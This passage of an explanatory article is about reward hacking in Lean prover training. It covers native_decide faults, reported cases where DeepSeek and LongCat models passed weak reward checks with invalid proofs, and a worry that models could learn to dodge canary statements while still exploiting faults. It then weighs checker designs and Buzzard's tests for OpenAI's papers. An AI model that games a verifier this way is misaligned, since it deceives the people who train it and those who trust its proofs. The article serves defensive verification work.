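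There seems to be no documented case in which reward led a model to a false proof through native evaluation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the published audits could easily have missed one. Vamshi and Yang removed proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so a proof with a false native result would have stayed in their totals. A case could also go unnoticed because most statements in training sets and benchmarks are true, and a proof of a true theorem that relies on a false computation looks like any other success.

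Models may also have had no need to exploit native evaluation. While a model can earn reward by redefining a term, training puts little pressure on it to find a mismatch between compiled code and the logic. That pressure grows once a team closes the easier loopholes.

### Which faults a model could hit by accident

In July 2025 Cameron Zwarich, who was then working on Lean's I/O bug, told Rute about wanting a plan to fix all the known bugs in `native_decide`. Zwarich gave priority to bugs that people were likely to meet when training models against Mathlib over bugs that only a deliberate attacker would use.

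The first group consists mainly of ordinary functions whose compiled versions give a wrong answer. A model can benefit from such a fault by accident if it writes a false claim that the compiled code happens to confirm, and models often write false claims. With the array fault of December 2025, for example, `native_decide` could have accepted a model's false claim that a sum was 0. Models that verify programs are more exposed to these faults than models that solve competition problems, because the recent faults affected machine integers, arrays and strings.

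Other faults need several unusual choices in the same proof, such as writing a replacement annotation, making it wrong, and using the mismatch to derive a contradiction. Suppose a model makes each such choice once in 100 attempts, independently of the others. An exploit with two choices then appears once in 10,000 attempts, or about 1,000 times in ten million. An exploit with five choices appears once in ten billion attempts, so the chance of seeing it in ten million attempts is about one in a thousand. Training doesn't gradually move the model toward the five-choice exploit either, because a proof with only four of the choices gets no reward.

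This estimate assumes blind sampling. A model that has read Lean's public discussions or source code could make all five choices together. For example, a short proof that derives a contradiction from Lean's step counter has been online since May 2025. As models get better at reading code, the distinction between accidental and deliberate faults becomes less useful for deciding what to fix first.

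Rute thought that wrong `implemented_by` annotations were the most likely problem in practice, but added that Lean's developers fix them as soon as somebody finds one. Those fixes only help people who upgrade, and Vamshi and Yang's experiments and the LongCat team's proof server both used Lean 4.15. That version dates from around the start of 2025, before the change that blocked the direct way to prove False through input and output. A team that trains on an old version of Lean should assume that its model can still use every fault that later versions fixed.

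### Designing the reward check

GasStationManager and Rute disagreed about how far a better checker could solve the problem. GasStationManager expected a constant arms race and wanted training methods that could cope with a checker that sometimes has bugs. Rute thought a small amount of heavily inspected code would leave little to attack without an ingenious exploit, such as one that uses a true bug in the kernel.

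The Collatz "disproof" later relied on such a bug, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying that this would keep happening. Both points support GasStationManager's position. But DeepSeek's and Meituan's models got past much weaker checks than the ones Rute had in mind, so most teams would still benefit a lot from a stricter check.

The published checks differ in what they require, and most of them let native evaluation through:

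| Check | What a proof has to satisfy | Result for a `native_decide` proof |
|---|---|---|
| Vamshi and Yang's reward during search | the file compiles without `sorry` | passes |
| LongCat's original reward | the file compiles and the theorem is unchanged | passes |
| LongCat's repaired reward | the rest of the file must not alter the problem either | apparently passes |
| Vamshi and Yang's audit | the axiom report doesn't contain `sorryAx` | passes |
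| comparator, permitting the standard axioms | the statement matches, the kernel accepts the proof, and no other axiom appears | fails |

#### Permitted axioms

The simplest way to exclude native evaluation is to permit only Lean's three standard axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking the axiom report, using a corrected version of Lean, and making the reward check as strict as possible. They would forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

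They say that comparator does not address the fault DeepSeek's model exploited. This seems too pessimistic. Comparator checks the exported file, so it should reject a theorem that is missing or depends on `sorryAx`. It also compares definitions, which should catch the LongCat model's tricks. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers already checks submissions with comparator.

The problem files need checking as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checker flagged 199 unproved assumptions in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. If a file assumes the statement the model is supposed to prove, the model can cite that assumption as its proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest Lean's `proof_wanted` command, which records a statement without making it available to later proofs.

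A strict check will reject some proofs of true theorems, including most of the harmless uses of `native_decide`. In training, rejecting good proofs slows learning, but this is safer than rewarding bad proofs, which teaches the model the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested the effect of lenient checks on a task unrelated to Lean. A small model trained on a checker that accepted too much, while an exact checker scored every output without influencing the training. Compared with training on the exact checker, one lenient checker lowered the true score in every repetition, and another did more harm.

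If native evaluation is banned, proof checking also needs time and memory limits, because models will write proofs that run some of the same calculations in the kernel. One of DeepSeek's valid miniF2F proofs, which counts the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, already took a lot of memory to check.

#### A fast check and a full check

Running several kernels on every attempt may be too slow for training. Rute proposed a fast check for the training loop and a full check, based on an extended `lean4checker`, for any published result. The full check would also run periodically during training to reveal faults in the fast one.

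A small random sample is enough to detect a fault that the model has begun to exploit widely. If 5 per cent of accepted proofs are false, fully checking 59 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the LongCat team's faulty run, where 71 per cent were fake, three proofs would have been enough. A fault that affects one accepted proof in 10,000 takes about 30,000 full checks for the same chance of detection. Sampling can therefore keep a fault from dominating training, but it will probably miss the first false proof to be accepted.

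Sampling works only if the full check can detect the fault. If both checks permit native axioms, they will accept a false one. A training system that allows native evaluation should therefore rerun some of the computations in the kernel, choosing the small ones that models seem to use most.

#### Statements known to be false

GasStationManager suggested adding statements known to be false to the training set as canaries. If the model "proves" one, the checker must have a fault. A variation is to include both a statement and its negation and check whether the model proves both. Unlike an axiom report, a canary can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, including a bug in the kernel.

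Ammanamanchi and colleagues in effect ran a small test of this kind. They gave two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Kimina, 20 benchmark problems that contained mistakes and were impossible to prove. Neither model "solved" any of them. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek's model proved three and Kimina's proved two. But 20 problems are too few to reveal much about rare faults. If the problems are a random sample, the result rules out only false success rates above 14 per cent per problem, with 95 per cent confidence.

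GasStationManager also warned that a team that throws away every model that proves a canary may be left with models that have learned to avoid canaries while still exploiting the fault elsewhere. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this would happen. Rute's simpler objection was that a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. If a model refuses to attempt a canary, the test provides no evidence about the checker. For tree search, the LongCat team even instructs the model to declare a statement unprovable when it thinks so.

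The false statements should therefore look plausible, such as true theorems with one number changed. When a model proves a false statement, the team should repair the checker and go back to a version of the model from before the exploit appeared. Punishing the model only for proving these canaries would teach it to recognise them.

#### A second model as reader

GasStationManager also suggested having a second model read each accepted proof and judge it without running Lean. In a trial, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both identified the unproved step in DeepSeek's faulty proof, but they also rejected the valid proof about numbers with three divisors because they couldn't follow its tactics. Thomas Zhu pointed out that o3 had reported some nonexistent errors in the faulty proof and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Those models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a model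 reviewer is more useful for choosing which proofs to examine than for deciding rewards, since the prover could learn to write invalid proofs that convince it.

#### Native evaluation for search but not for credit

Even if proofs that rely on native evaluation earn no reward, a model can still run `native_decide` while it works to test quickly whether a claim is true, and then submit a proof that the kernel checks in full. If the native answer is wrong, the model wastes some time but earns no reward from the error.

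A reduced reward would not have the same effect. Suppose a native proof earns 0.5 instead of 1, and one native proof passes in a group of 16 while the other attempts fail. The average and the standard deviation are then both half what they would be with the full reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the discount cancels and the proof still has a weight of 3.9. On hard statements, where no fully checked proof competes with it, the model would learn to use native evaluation just as strongly as with the full reward.

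This policy excludes theorems that the kernel can't check in a reasonable time, such as those that depend on a large solver certificate. GasStationManager expected some people to want native evaluation. For them, the training system could provide a fixed Boolean checker with a soundness theorem and run it natively, while the model supplies only the certificate. As with `bv_decide`, the compiler remains in the trusted base, but the team has only one program to test.

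### Buzzard's tests and OpenAI's 722 papers

Readers have to make similar checks when a company publishes proofs without showing how it trained or rewarded the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

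In November, Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, proposed a series of tests for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean". He thinks Lean code provides an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs testing first.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean theorem matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the OpenAI results, the Lean code leaves out the main theorem. Excluding those leaves about 250 of the 722 papers, roughly a third, whose code might verify the main claim. One of the excluded papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but does not prove the conjecture.

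Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. In October and November 2026, people were preparing a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

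A proof can be evidence that its statement was formalized correctly, because a mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false, and a false theorem has no proof. This reasoning fails if the mistake makes the theorem easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. The reasoning also fails if the proof depends on a false native result, because false theorems then have proofs too. Anyone using a proof as evidence for its statement should therefore read the axiom report first.

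The next test is whether the code compiles, which someone outside OpenAI should confirm. Compiling doesn't rule out native evaluation, since a proof by `native_decide` compiles like any other. Running comparator on each result, with only the three standard axioms permitted, would rule out both native evaluation and missing proofs. OpenAI seems to have prepared at least some of its code for comparator, since the Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder called "ComparatorChallenges". When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically run the tests on OpenAI's papers, although Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail.
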